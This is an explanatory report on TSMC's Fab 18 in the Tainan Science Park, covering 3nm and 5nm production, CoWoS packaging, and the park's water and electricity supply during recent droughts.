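# Tainan's Chip Industry: TSMC's Fab 18, Water, Power and Earthquakes

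## The Tainan Science Park and TSMC's Fab 18

The Tainan Science Park is a government-run industrial campus of about 10 square kilometres on the northern side of Tainan, a city on Taiwan's southwestern plain. Its most important tenant is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest foundry. A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC's Fab 18, in the park, makes the generations of chip that the industry labels 5nm and 3nm, which include most of the processors that train and run large AI models. Events in Tainan such as the droughts of 2021, 2023 and 2026 or the earthquakes of 2016 and 2025 can therefore have effects far beyond Taiwan.

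### The park and its tenants

Taiwan's cabinet backed the idea of a science park in the south in July 1993 and approved the development plan in May 1995. A second block of land added in 2001 brought the Tainan campus to roughly its present size, spread over the districts of Xinshi, Shanhua and Anding. It is one of six campuses in the Southern Taiwan Science Park (STSP), which stretches from Chiayi County in the north to Pingtung in the south under a single bureau. Taiwanese newspapers call both the STSP and the Tainan campus Nanke, so figures for the two are easy to mix up.

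The mix-up matters less than it might because Tainan accounts for nearly all of the group's revenue. All six campuses together had revenue of NT$2.495 trillion from January to August 2026, up 36.5% on the year before, according to park bureau figures in *南科115年1-8月營收成長36.50％* (于, 2026). The Tainan campus alone had NT$2.34 trillion (about US$74 billion), or 94% of the total, according to an October 2026 city government statement reported in *台積電宣布臺南再蓋新廠 南市府：積極協助行政程序* (黃, 2026). In all of 2009, the STSP had sales of NT$461 billion and 130 companies. By 1 October 2026, it had 304 approved companies, according to the bureau's count in *國科會35次會議核准南科3家投資進駐園區* (于, 2026).

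The STSP took in close to NT$1.78 trillion in the first half of 2026, according to 三立新聞網's *漂亮！億級資本大舉壓境 三大科學園區營收創新高* (2026). That was about half of the NT$3.54 trillion that 中央社's *AI動能強勁 科學園區上半年營收3.54兆元創同期新高* (2026) reports for Taiwan's three science-park groups combined.

Chips bring in 88% of the STSP's revenue. Besides TSMC, the Tainan campus houses United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a smaller Taiwanese foundry that makes older generations of chips, and the display maker Innolux. Flat panels were once the park's other major business but are now a sideline. In the first eight months of 2026, the bureau's optoelectronics category, which includes panels, grew by 1.5%, while chips grew by 38%.

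Chang Ting-yuan, who heads the city's economic development bureau, put TSMC's investment in Tainan at more than NT$1.86 trillion and its direct high-tech jobs there at more than 11,300. Both figures appear to date from December 2022, when TSMC gave the same numbers for Fab 18 alone. If the city has reused them, they leave out TSMC's older fabs in Tainan and anything it has committed since, and the true totals are higher.

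### How a wafer becomes an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator, a chip used to train and run AI models, starts as part of a wafer, a polished silicon disc 300 millimetres across. The fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film and projects a pattern onto it. For the finest layers of a 5nm or 3nm chip, the fab uses extreme ultraviolet light, which a machine produces by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. A developer washes away part of the film, and a plasma or chemical bath then removes material from the areas the film no longer covers. Other machines add metal or insulator, implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, and polish the surface flat. The fab repeats this cycle dozens of times over several months, with a new pattern each time, to complete the transistors and wiring on a leading-edge wafer.

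The fab rinses wafers repeatedly between processing steps because etching and polishing leave residue, and a speck far too small to see can ruin a transistor. Tap water leaves minerals behind as it dries, so the fab makes ultrapure water, which has almost all dissolved matter removed. A single wafer requires thousands of litres of it. Cooling towers and the scrubbers that clean exhaust gases also use water.

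The fab needs electricity for its lasers and vacuum pumps, and for the fans that keep cleanroom air moving day and night. One extreme-ultraviolet machine draws on the order of a megawatt. A steady supply matters as much as the amount of power, because a voltage dip lasting a fraction of a second can stop a machine halfway through a step and may ruin the wafer inside. Each wafer takes months to process, so the fab cannot quickly replace the ones it loses.

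Once the wiring is complete, probes test each chip on the wafer. A saw or laser then cuts the wafer apart, and the good chips go on to packaging, which for an AI accelerator is itself a demanding manufacturing process.

The labels "5nm" and "3nm" are names for manufacturing generations, or process nodes, and no part of a 3nm chip has to measure three nanometres. Each label also covers a family of variants. TSMC's annual report for 2025 describes "4nm", for instance, as an enhanced version of 5nm, so any account of what Tainan makes should count it with 5nm, not as a separate generation.

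### Fab 18

TSMC broke ground on Fab 18 in January 2018. Like the company's other large fabs, it is a row of similar factories, which TSMC numbers as phases. This is why counts of "fabs" in Tainan vary so much. Chang counted 20 completed TSMC plants in the city. 梁's 2026 advertising feature *產值第一只是序章 全球罕見「半導體超級聚落」正在台南成形* also counted 20, made up of 17 wafer fabs and three packaging plants, but it named only three wafer fabs by TSMC's own numbering, Fabs 6, 14 and 18. The totals differ because the count of 17 treats each phase as a fab.

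The first three phases of Fab 18 were for 5nm, and volume production began there in 2020. TSMC held a ceremony at the fab on 29 December 2022 to mark the start of 3nm volume production. The annual report is consistent with that date, as it puts 3nm in its fourth year of volume production in 2025.

TSMC has said little about Fab 18's capacity. At the groundbreaking in 2018, it estimated that the three 5nm phases would together produce more than a million wafers a year, or over 83,000 a month. The company has since begun moving 5nm machines to 3nm, so that estimate is a poor guide to current output. In 2022, TSMC said each phase has about 58,000 square metres of cleanroom, roughly double that of a standard fab for processor chips.

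Chip designers usually disclose the process node they use. Nvidia says its H100 and Blackwell accelerators use versions of TSMC's 4nm process, which is part of the 5nm family. AMD's MI300 series has 5nm compute chips, and its MI350 series moved to 3nm. Amazon and Microsoft say that Trainium3 and Maia 200, respectively, are 3nm chips. The trade press reports that Nvidia's Rubin also uses 3nm. When discussing AI accelerators in its annual report, TSMC names no customers, but it says the newest ones in 2025 relied on 2nm and 3nm.

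Chip designers seldom name the fab that makes their chips, so most statements that a given accelerator "comes from Fab 18" are inferences from its process node. How reliable the inference is depends on the node. It has become weaker for the 5nm family, because TSMC's first Arizona fab also makes chips on 4nm, which is part of that family. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC publicly celebrated the first Blackwell wafer made there, so a Blackwell chip could have come from either Taiwan or Arizona.

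The inference is much stronger for 3nm. TSMC's second Arizona fab won't start 3nm production until the third quarter of 2027, and its second fab in Japan won't until 2028, according to the October 2026 earnings call transcript published in *台积电法说会* (张, 2026). A 3nm accelerator on sale in late 2026 therefore almost certainly came from Taiwan, and Tainan is the Taiwanese site TSMC's executives name when they discuss 3nm capacity.

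In the third quarter of 2026, 3nm chips made up 33% of TSMC's wafer revenue and 5nm chips another 28%. These figures are company-wide and include Arizona, so the two nodes' production in Tainan brings in at most 61% of wafer revenue, but that total still gives a fair idea of how much TSMC depends on Tainan. The mix is shifting quickly toward 3nm. In the first quarter, the shares were 25% for 3nm and 36% for 5nm, and total revenue grew by 30% between the two quarters. If wafer revenue grew at the same pace, sales of 5nm chips stayed about flat while sales of 3nm chips rose by some 70%.

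### The new fabs

TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once the node reaches its target capacity, and invests in the next one instead. On 16 April 2026, C.C. Wei, the chairman and chief executive, announced an exception for 3nm in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). When an analyst asked which applications were behind it, Wei named AI and high-performance computing.

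TSMC was making the exception in Tainan in two ways that April. It is converting 5nm machines at the site to 3nm work, which raises 3nm output without a new building but reduces 5nm output. It is also adding a 3nm fab to its cluster in the park, with volume production due in the first half of 2027. On 15 October 2026, Wei said that this fab was on schedule and announced another 3nm fab in Tainan for the first half of 2028. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reports that neither TSMC nor the city has disclosed the cost or capacity of the 2028 fab.

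Those dates are surprisingly soon. In April, Wei gave a rule of thumb of two to three years to build a fab and another one or two to reach mass production, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC expanding 3nm capacity in Taiwan, U.S., Japan* (2026). Yet the first new Tainan fab is due to go from announcement to production in about a year, and the second in 15 to 20 months. Most likely, TSMC had a building, or at least a prepared site, well before it told investors what would go inside. If so, an announcement date doesn't reliably show when a fab begins to need land, water and power.

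The third project is on different land, and its purpose is less certain. *TSMC aims to complete new Tainan fab in 2028 amid AI-driven expansion* (Chang and Kao, 2026) draws on TSMC's filings for the environmental impact assessment, a public review in which developers must declare a project's water and power demand, among other things. The filings describe a 15.46-hectare site with about 8 hectares for production. TSMC expects the fab to create about 1,400 direct jobs and about 500 more at contractors and suppliers. Construction was to start in 2026, with completion and occupancy permits in 2028.

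The site is in Anding district, in Block A of a special planning district that the city is developing around the park. *展現「臺南速度」！台積電完成地上權簽約 半導體產業再添關鍵里程碑* (蔡, 2026) reports that on 9 June 2026 the city and TSMC signed an agreement giving the company a 50-year right to build on 22 plots there, while the city keeps ownership of the land. The city says that TSMC's construction team first visited the mayor, Huang Wei-che, only at the end of 2025, and that this is the first time the company has built on land owned by a local government.

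The city said in October that the Anding site would make 2nm chips and that work had begun. TSMC had left the question open in March. In his prepared remarks on the April and October calls, Wei placed 2nm production in Hsinchu, in the north, and in Kaohsiung, south of Tainan. He was describing current production, so his remarks don't contradict the city, but the city is the only source for the 2nm plan at Anding. The plan could still change, since TSMC has just shown that it is willing to use new buildings for 3nm.

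| Project | Node | Site | Date | Basis for the node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First new 3nm fab | 3nm | Existing TSMC cluster in the park | Volume production in first half of 2027 | TSMC, April 2026 |
| Second new 3nm fab | 3nm | Tainan | Volume production in first half of 2028 | TSMC, October 2026 |
| Anding fab | 2nm | City-owned land in Block A | Building complete in 2028 | City government, October 2026 |

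The dates in the table mark different stages. Machines still have to be installed and tuned after a fab gets its occupancy permit, so the Anding fab will probably reach volume production well after the second 3nm fab, though the table lists 2028 for both. None of the three is part of the large new science park the government plans at Shalun, in another part of Tainan.

### CoWoS and the AP8 packaging plant

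An AI company can't use a processor chip until it has memory beside it. Training and running a model requires moving enormous amounts of data in and out of memory, and ordinary circuit-board wiring is too slow and has too few connections. Accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), vertical stacks of memory chips placed millimetres from the processor.

CoWoS, short for chip on wafer on substrate, is TSMC's main way of joining processors and memory. Processor chips and memory stacks sit side by side on a thin layer called an interposer, whose very fine wiring connects them. TSMC then mounts the assembly on a base that connects to the circuit board. TSMC sells three versions. In CoWoS-S, the interposer is a piece of silicon, which allows the densest wiring. CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with thin layers of metal wiring, which makes products simpler to design and supports larger ones.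 CoWoS-L combines those layers with small silicon bridges, which put the densest wiring only where chips need it, and TSMC offers it for larger accelerators.

A lithography machine can expose only about 860 square millimetres in one shot, an area called the reticle limit. Designers who want a bigger accelerator have to join several chips in one package. Wei said in October that TSMC was mass-producing packages of five times the reticle size and developing versions of nine and fourteen times. Fewer of these larger packages fit on each round wafer, so demand for packaging space can grow even when the number of accelerators does not.

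TSMC benefited from the display industry's decline in August 2024, when it agreed to buy a disused Innolux display factory in the park for NT$17.14 billion, then a little over US$500 million. The plant became AP8, for "advanced packaging". Display factories are very large and already have power and water connections. Advanced packaging needs clean rooms too, though its features are much coarser than a transistor's. The purchase spared TSMC the wait for a new building at a time when packaging was limiting the supply of accelerators, and the price was less than 1% of the NT$1.86 trillion investment in Fab 18. The 2026 advertising feature lists AP8 alongside AP2, TSMC's older packaging site in Tainan.

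TSMC does not report CoWoS output by plant, so estimates of how many wafers AP8 will process each month come from analysts and suppliers. These estimates change as TSMC moves machines between sites, so any single figure is uncertain.

TSMC can now package Fab 18's chips inside the park, but it can also send them to its packaging plants elsewhere in Taiwan.

### Tainan beside Chiayi and Kaohsiung

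Chiayi, about 40 kilometres north of the Tainan park, may become TSMC's main packaging site. In July 2026, Wu Cheng-wen, head of the National Science and Technology Council, the ministry in charge of the science parks, said that TSMC would build three more advanced packaging plants in the second phase of the Chiayi park, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to build 3 more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi Science Park* (2026). TSMC already had other plants under way there. Chiayi has land for a series of plants, while Tainan got AP8 because a building happened to be for sale. Tainan's share of packaging could well shrink as a result, even as its output grows.

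TSMC makes 2nm chips in Kaohsiung, about 45 kilometres to the south. Wei has said that TSMC reserves land in Taiwan for its newest node because early production has to stay close to research and development. He named Kaohsiung and Hsinchu as the two places where 2nm output was rising. The node brought in 8% of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 61% for 3nm and 5nm combined. TSMC expects annual capacity for the 2nm family to more than double in 2027.

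The park statistics may already show the first signs of that shift. In the first eight months of 2026, revenue grew 36.5% across the whole STSP and 33.5% at its Tainan campus. This implies that the other five campuses roughly doubled their combined revenue, from about NT$75 billion to about NT$155 billion. TSMC's Kaohsiung fab is on one of them, and its new 2nm output is a plausible cause. The five campuses still earned only about a fifteenth as much as Tainan.

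## Drought and water supply from 2021 to 2026

Most of Tainan's rain falls between May and September, first in the "plum rains" of early summer and then in typhoons. The winter half of the year is dry, and the city relies on water its reservoirs stored the summer before. The largest reservoir is Zengwen, in the hills on the border with Chiayi. It feeds the Wushantou reservoir, and together they irrigate the Chiayi-Tainan plain and supply homes and the science park. A third reservoir, Nanhua, mainly supplies households.

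A summer without typhoons therefore tends to lead to a water shortage the following spring. The Water Resources Agency (水利署) told a public hearing in May 2025 that low rainfall had caused supply cuts for homes, industry or farms in Tainan in seven of the previous ten years, according to its *規劃設計階段民眾參與紀錄表* (2025).

### The droughts of 2021 and 2023

No typhoon made landfall in Taiwan in 2020, for the first time in 56 years. In the drought that followed, the government restricted farming first, cancelling irrigation for the first rice crop of 2021 on the Chiayi-Tainan plain and paying farmers to leave their land fallow. Across Taiwan, such suspensions eventually covered about 74,000 hectares, roughly a fifth of all irrigated land.

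Limits on other users follow a colour-coded alert. At yellow, the state water company lowers the pressure in the mains at night. At orange, it also cuts supply to large users by a set percentage, and at red it shuts off whole districts in rotation. Tainan went to orange in late February 2021. Zengwen Reservoir fell to around a tenth of its capacity that spring and kept dropping.

Taichung, in central Taiwan, went on red alert for water in April. Households there had no tap water two days a week, and the science parks had to cut their water use by 15%. The 15% cut did not apply to Tainan or Fab 18.

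TSMC began ordering water by tanker truck in February 2021, at first in small amounts as a rehearsal. In April it told investors that it expected no material effect on its operations. Trucks could have covered only a small shortfall. The park has recently used an estimated 150,000 tonnes a day, which would take 7,500 trips by a 20-tonne tanker.

Heavy rain in June 2021 ended the shortage, but not for long. By late February 2023, Tainan and Chiayi had gone more than 560 days without significant rain, Focus Taiwan (2023) reported. According to Taipei Times (2023), the Zengwen and Wushantou reservoirs together held only about 200 million tonnes that January, when the government again suspended irrigation for the first rice crop, and 152 million tonnes, or 26% of capacity, six weeks later.

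The water company began lowering water pressure in Tainan in December 2022, and the city returned to an orange water alert in 2023, according to 水利署's *113 年工業用水量統計報告*. By April, Zengwen Reservoir was at 11% of capacity. *Epic drought in Taiwan pits farmers against high-tech factories for water*, an NPR report from Tainan that month carried by Michigan Public, describes 2023 as the third year in a row that rice farmers in the south could not plant. Many of the largest chip factories were using about 10% less water than usual.

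### Turning wastewater into water for wafers

In 2021 the park's only large source of water was the public supply. TSMC opened a reclaimed water plant in September 2022. The city opened two more, Yongkang that December and Anping in April 2023, in the middle of the drought. A third municipal plant, Rende, began supplying the park in 2025.

The municipal plants treat household sewage. Screens and settling tanks remove the solids, and bacteria digest most of the organic matter. An ordinary sewage works would then release the water, but a reclaimed water plant pumps it through fine filters, which stop particles and bacteria, and then under pressure through reverse-osmosis membranes, which hold back most dissolved salts. The salts leave in a stream of salty wastewater, so much of the water never reaches a factory. In 2024 the Anping plant took in about 65,500 tonnes a day on average and delivered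 36,400.

Factory effluent is harder to clean because its contents change with what the fabs are doing. In *中鼎深耕水處理領域 打造多元水資源典範*, 李, 蘇 and 黃 (2026) describe how their employer, the engineering company CTCI, treats the effluent at TSMC's plant. The process includes a biological stage, a chemical stage and sand filters. Many urea molecules pass through reverse-osmosis membranes because they are small and uncharged. TSMC and its research partners developed a more efficient way to remove urea, according to 鉅亨網's 2022 report on the plant.

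The result is close to ultrapure water, but the fab still has to purify it further. Ion-exchange resins remove the last salts, ultraviolet light breaks down traces of organic matter, and other equipment removes dissolved gas. TSMC has used the plant's water on wafers since July 2023. CTCI also receives the water from Yongkang and Anping, monitors its quality, and sends it to the fabs along with its own.

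CTCI financed, designed and built the plant, owns it, and will run it for 20 years. TSMC pays only for the water it uses.

The delivery figures below come from the Water Resources Agency's survey for 2024, *市政再生水廠供水量調查*, and are averages for the days when each plant supplied water.

| Plant | Source of the water | Capacity (tonnes per day) | Average delivery in 2024 (tonnes per day) |
|---|---|---|---|
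| Anping | Household sewage | 37,500 | 36,393 |
| Yongkang | Household sewage | 15,500 | 8,660 |
| Rende | Household sewage | 8,000 | Not yet open |
| TSMC's plant | Factory wastewater | 20,000 | 14,858 |

Four plants can supply the park with about 81,000 tonnes of reclaimed water a day. The three that were open in 2024 delivered an average of about 58,000 a day that year. Two lower totals for the park appeared in 2026, each leaving out one plant. Taiwan News gave 61,000 tonnes a day, the combined capacity of Anping, Yongkang and Rende. The CTCI engineers gave 67,000 for TSMC's plant, Yongkang and Anping. This figure seems to combine the capacity of TSMC's plant with actual deliveries from the other two, because if TSMC's plant accounts for 20,000, the remaining 47,000 is close to the 45,000 that Yongkang and Anping delivered in 2024. The two totals can't be added together because both include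 Anping and Yongkang.

Expansion of the reclaimed water plants is behind schedule. In 2022 TSMC expected its plant to reach 36,000 tonnes a day by 2026. In June 2026 the CTCI engineers put it at 20,000, with an increase to 30,000 planned but no date given. The Water Resources Agency also scheduled Anping to expand to 60,000 tonnes a day and Yongkang to 20,000 in 2026. However, the 61,000 tonnes a day that Taiwan News reported during that year's drought still matches the older capacities.

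### How much water the park uses

Figures in the engineers' article also suggest that the whole park used roughly 137,000 to 164,000 tonnes of water a day. TSMC's plant supplied more than 15 million tonnes between July 2023 and the end of 2025, an average of about 16,400 tonnes a day over 915 days. The engineers say this was 10% to 12% of the park's daily use.

Official figures are consistent with this. The agency's figure of 14,858 tonnes a day for 2024 fits an average of 16,400 over a period when output was rising. The agency also estimates that manufacturers in Tainan City used 199 million tonnes in 2024, or about 545,000 a day, excluding reclaimed water. With reclaimed water added, the park would account for about a quarter of the city's industrial use, a plausible share for its largest industrial site. This check is rough because the agency calculates city totals from factory land area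 and each industry's average water use per hectare.

On these numbers, reclaimed water met 35% to 42% of the park's needs in 2024, and most of the remaining 80,000 to 105,000 tonnes a day came from the public supply. Tainan as a whole used 986,000 tonnes of tap water a day in March 2025, according to the Water Resources Agency's supply chart, so the park's share was around a tenth.

### Farmers, fabs and the price of water

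Yang Kuanwei, a tomato farmer in Tainan, told NPR in 2023 that farmers barely had enough water and that the government was diverting even more of it to others. Yang thinks a country that can't import everything it eats should treat farming as a matter of security. Zhang Meixue, who heads a local farmers' association, argued that flooded paddies keep the soil moist and the ground cool, and that this benefit is lost when the government pays farmers not to plant. Gene You, a water management specialist at National Taiwan University, criticised the government for giving chipmakers whatever water they ask for because the economy depends on them.

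The main reply is that farming takes about 70% of Taiwan's water and industry only about 10%, so no other cut can save as much in a bad year. On the Chiayi-Tainan plain, the second rice crop of 2026 needed nearly 350 million tonnes, almost twice as much as the first, according to *47天激增一座「翡翠水庫」水量！曾文水庫重啟發電、二期農灌* (林, 2026). Cancelling a first crop would therefore free about 180 million tonnes, enough to supply the whole park for three years at 50 to 60 million tonnes a year.

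Most of the saved water was for the city's general supply, of which the park takes about a tenth, so farmers did not lose their crops for the fabs alone. The park's share may have been higher in 2021, before it had reclaimed water, but the park was also smaller then. The farmers have a much stronger case that the burden was shared unfairly, because in both droughts the government cancelled an entire rice crop but asked factories to cut their use by a small percentage.

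Other critics say the supply in dispute is too small, and they blame silt, leaks and low water prices. Zengwen Reservoir was built in the 1970s to hold more than 700 million tonnes. In June 2026 it was listed as 9.32% full with 41.9 million tonnes, which implies a usable capacity of only about 450 million. Part of the gap is water that lies too low to use, but sediment accounts for much of it. The state water company lost roughly 13% of its water to leaks in the early 2020s. At that rate, Tainan would lose almost 130,000 tonnes a day, nearly as much as the park uses.

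When these droughts struck, the water company had not raised its tariff since 1994. Prices ranged from NT$7.35 a tonne for the first few tonnes to about NT$12 (about 40 US cents) for large users. The state also covers farmers' irrigation fees. In February 2023 the government introduced a surcharge of NT$3 a tonne on users of more than 9,000 tonnes a month, charged only in the dry months from November to April. Companies that recycle enough water pay a lower rate.

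The surcharge is too small to change what a chipmaker does. If it applied at the full rate to every tonne the park takes from the public supply, it would total less than NT$60 million for a dry season, a tiny fraction of the campus's revenue. Reclaimed water usually costs more than tap water even with the surcharge. TSMC buys it because the supply doesn't depend on rain, and aims to replace at least 60% of the tap water at its Taiwanese sites with reclaimed water by 2030.

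### The 2026 drought

The next drought tested these measures. Between November 2025 and the following spring, the catchments of southern Taiwan's reservoirs had 34% to 58% of their usual rain, and some areas had their driest spell since 1951. In March 2026 the Water Resources Agency announced lower night-time water pressure for households and voluntary water savings of up to 7% by industry (Chin, 2026, *Water rationing imposed after extremely dry winter*). The agency considered 7% the most that factories could save without harming production.

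Those were national measures, and Tainan was less affected. Its alert stayed at normal and households kept full water pressure, according to *台南人免排隊提水、洗澡水壓仍強 全靠水利署2大隱藏版神操作* (廖, 2026). The authorities encouraged Tainan's industry to save 7% of its water, and the city prepared 19 emergency wells that could supply factories with up to 30,000 tonnes a day.

The government also irrigated the first rice crop, which it had not done in 2021 or 2023. Deliveries ran until the end of May. On 4 June, Zengwen Reservoir was 9.32% full.

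According to the Taipei Times, Tsai Sheng-fu, head of the Irrigation Agency, said in spring 2026 that the Zengwen and Wushantou reservoirs held at least a third more water than in 2021 and 2023, and credited dredging, better canals and earlier water management. The Water Resources Agency's southern office credited the pipeline between the Zengwen and Nanhua reservoirs, the Central News Agency reported on 6 June.

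The reservoir records suggest that high storage at the start of the year mattered more. On 23 January, Zengwen held 331 million tonnes and Wushantou held 54 million (Water Resources Agency, 2026). The table compares the two reservoirs' combined storage in 2023 and 2026. The later readings come from the Water Resources Agency in March and May, and from 林 in July.

| Date | Zengwen and Wushantou together (million tonnes) |
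|---|---|
| Mid-January 2023 | About 200 |
| Late February 2023 | 152 |
| 23 January 2026 | 385 |
| 18 March 2026 | 203 |
| 20 May 2026 | 76 |
| 21 July 2026 | 430 |

Tainan had about 185 million tonnes more water in January 2026 than in January 2023, which is roughly what a first rice crop needs. That difference alone probably explains why farmers could plant in 2026. Some of the extra water may have come from careful management, because the agency had been controlling dam releases and irrigation waste since June 2025. But the 2023 drought had been building for more than 560 days, whereas the 2026 drought was a single dry season.

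The measures contributed less. Kaohsiung sent about 25 million tonnes of water north to Tainan from October 2025, according to figures that 廖 took from a local Facebook page. The reclaimed water plants would have added about 12 million tonnes between November and early June at their 2024 rate, and perhaps 17 million at full capacity. A 7% saving across the park is only about 10,000 tonnes a day, or roughly a million tonnes over three months. The Zengwen-Nanhua pipeline carried about 20 million tonnes, which kept Nanhua from running low but added nothing to the total, because the water came from Zengwen.

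The transfers and reclaimed water total around 40 million tonnes. Not all of this was new, because Kaohsiung was already sending Tainan about 90,000 tonnes a day in March 2025, close to the rate during the drought. Still, Zengwen held only 42 million tonnes at its low point in June, and could have been almost empty without this water.

Summer rain then raised reservoir levels. On 3 June the three reservoirs held about 72 million tonnes, enough for a month of public supply, according to Washinmura's *Rainfall in Catchment Areas Less Than 50% of Historical Average* (2026). CNA's *南化水庫滿水位溢流 曾文水庫蓄水率重回5成* (2026) reported that by 26 June Nanhua was overflowing and Zengwen was back to 50%. Typhoons Mekkhala and Bavi helped bring Zengwen to 86% by 21 July. On 24 August it was full, and its operators planned to release water after days of rain that had caused damage in Tainan, according to 楊's *連日豪雨灌飽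 曾文水庫趁雨勢稍緩下午6時調節性放水* (2026).

The measures have therefore not yet been tested in a drought like those of 2021 and 2023, when the reservoirs were already low at the start of the dry season. If the rain had come a month later in 2026, Tainan would probably have needed the cuts it avoided.

### Pipelines and desalination

The government is building more water links between regions. A project connecting the irrigation systems of Yunlin, Chiayi and Tainan opened in March 2026 and should make another 70 million tonnes a year usable across the three areas, according to FTV News' *Project connecting irrigation systems in Southern Taiwan completed* (2026). Six of the 16 major pipelines in the national programme were still under construction in June, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's water supply stable through September* (2026). In October the Water Resources Agency hoped to complete the network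 within two to three years, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan aims to finish water pipeline network in 2-3 years* (2026). Pipelines help most when one region has water to spare, but in 2021 central and southern Taiwan were both short.

Desalinating seawater avoids that problem, and the agency is planning a plant in Jiangjun, on Tainan's coast. The first phase would produce 100,000 tonnes a day, with room for a second of the same size. The project passed its environmental review in July 2022 and won cabinet approval in April 2023. The agency budgeted NT$9.5 billion for construction and NT$11.5 billion for 15 years of operation, according to 水利署 (2024). It intends to reduce output in summer, when rain is plentiful and electricity demand is high. The project reached its pre-construction hearing in May 2025, and in March 2026 the agency said it wanted to speed up construction.

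At that hearing, fishing communities worried about the brine, which amounts to about 60% of the seawater the plant takes in. The agency replied that its modelling showed salinity returning to near normal within 300 metres of the outlet. Residents and city councillors also asked why water once meant for the science park would now go into the public network. The agency said it would mix the water with ordinary tap water and distribute it across the region.

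That change matters less than it might seem, because the first phase would produce about as much water as the park now takes from the public supply, and any extra tonne in shared pipes eases the shortage for every user. Who benefits in the end depends on how fast the park grows. If Anping, Yongkang and TSMC's plant all reach their planned sizes, the park will have about 37,000 tonnes a day more reclaimed water than it had in the 2026 drought. If the two new 3nm fabs and the Anding fab together need more than that, they will have to take the rest from the same supply as Tainan's households and farms.

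## Electricity supply and earthquakes

A power failure or an earthquake can ruin wafers that have been in production for months. Fabs get seconds of warning at most, whereas Tainan can see a water shortage coming months ahead from its reservoir levels.

### How much electricity TSMC uses

TSMC used about 25.55 billion kilowatt-hours in Taiwan in 2024, around 9% of the island's total, according to Digital Citizen's *Taiwan’s Proposed Energy Law Could Force TSMC to Build More Power*. That is an average of 2.9 gigawatts. Estimates of its share in 2023 range from 8.4%, which Taipei Times (2025) attributes to S&P Global Ratings, to nearly 10%, which *TSMC taps wind power as AI chip demand soars* (2026) attributes to the International Energy Agency.

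Those totals do not list Fab 18 separately, but its demand can be roughly estimated from a newer fab. In June 2024 Kaohsiung approved the environmental review of TSMC's third fab there, with an estimated peak demand of 210 megawatts and annual use of 1.8 billion kilowatt-hours, Taiwan News reported. Constant use at that peak would total 1.84 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so TSMC evidently expects the fab to run near peak demand year-round. Fab 18 has eight phases. Even if each draws only half as much as the Kaohsiung fab, together they need more than 800 megawatts.

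The Anding fab will probably need about as much electricity as the one in Kaohsiung. The sites are similar in size (15.5 and 17 hectares), and the city expects Anding to make 2nm chips, as TSMC does in Kaohsiung. If the two new 3nm fabs also need a similar amount, the three projects will add roughly 630 megawatts to Tainan's demand. Over a year, that is about 2% of Taiwan's current electricity use.

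Newer nodes use more power partly because of extreme ultraviolet lithography, which has no substitute for the finest patterns. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine must work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors. Each mirror absorbs about 30% of the light that reaches it, so only about 3% is left after ten mirrors. The laser that produces the light also wastes most of its energy.

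The lithography machines can't account for most of TSMC's electricity use. The company had more than 80 of them in 2022, according to Asiae's *Taiwan's TSMC to Use One-Eighth of Total Power in 3 Years*. At about a megawatt each, 80 machines would draw less than 3% of the company's average load in 2024. Most of the rest goes to the other machines and to the cleanroom. A wafer on a newer node goes through more etching, coating and cleaning steps, so it spends more time in both.

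The pace of demand growth is much less certain. S&P projected that TSMC would use 23.7% of Taiwan's electricity in 2030, which news reports often round to a quarter, but this now looks too high. Taipower, the state power company, estimates internally that the whole chip industry will increase its annual use from about 52 billion kilowatt-hours in 2026 to 110 billion in 2035, according to TrendForce's *AI Demand Drives Semiconductor Electricity Consumption to Double Over Ten Years* (2026). At a steady rate of growth, the industry would use about 73 billion in 2030, less than the roughly 76 billion that S&P's share would require for TSMC alone.

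Earlier forecasts were also too high. The 2022 Asiae article forecast a 12.5% share for TSMC in 2025, which would have meant a rise from 9% in one year. Taiwan's total consumption fell by 0.3% in 2025 while its economy grew by 8.76%, according to Eco-Business' *Taiwan raises power demand forecast on AI, chip industry growth*. The government has nonetheless raised its forecast of annual demand growth to 2035 from 1.7% to 2.5%, citing chips and AI data centres.

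Who pays for the electricity is also disputed. Taipower lost an average of NT$0.9 on each kilowatt-hour in 2023. At that rate, TSMC's consumption added NT$18.4 billion to Taipower's deficit, according to a calculation reported by the Taipei Times, and the public will eventually have to cover it. Because the average loss is for all customers, the figure is only a rough guide to what TSMC cost Taipower.

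### Power from outside the city

About 70% of Tainan's electricity comes from other counties, the economic affairs ministry said, as reported by the Environmental Information Center, a Taiwanese environmental news service. One of the nearest large plants is Hsinta, on the Kaohsiung coast, where a fire damaged a gas unit in September 2025. The economic affairs minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said Unit 1 was still operating, which limited the disruption, according to TVBS News' *Hsinta Power Plant fire exposes gas facility safety concerns* (2025).

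President Lai Ching-te has promised to meet the chip industry's needs in full. He pointed to Taipower's operating reserve, which he said was consistently at 20%, according to Yeh and Chung in *Industry’s need for water, electricity will be met*. The reserve is the spare generating capacity across the island at a given moment. A high reserve is good evidence that there is no general shortage of power plants, but a fab can still lose power when the reserve is high. In April 2021, construction workers cut an underground cable in the Tainan park, and part of TSMC's Fab 14 lost power for several hours.

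Spare generating capacity doesn't help much if the fuel doesn't arrive. Taiwan imports almost all of its natural gas, by ship, and stores less than two weeks' supply. Roughly 30% of the gas has come from Qatar through the Strait of Hormuz, so the 2026 war in Iran put much of the supply at risk.

Taiwan became more dependent on gas in May 2025, when it closed its last nuclear reactor, at the Maanshan plant on the southern tip of the island. The reactor could produce about 950 megawatts, enough for four or five fabs like the one in Kaohsiung. According to Taiwan News, environmental groups opposed a restart and argued that Taiwan should not go ahead without a full risk assessment. In a referendum that August, most voters favoured restarting the plant, but too few took part for the result to count.

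Taipower planned to submit a restart plan to the nuclear regulator in March 2026, according to the environmental group CET Taiwan. The government then scheduled a second vote, for 28 November, on scrapping the "nuclear-free homeland" pledge. Approval would allow the ruling party to change course, according to The Star's *Will Taiwan's referendum bring back nuclear power* (2026). Reactors would still have to pass safety inspections before restarting, so the vote could not bring back nuclear power in time for the fabs that open in 2027.

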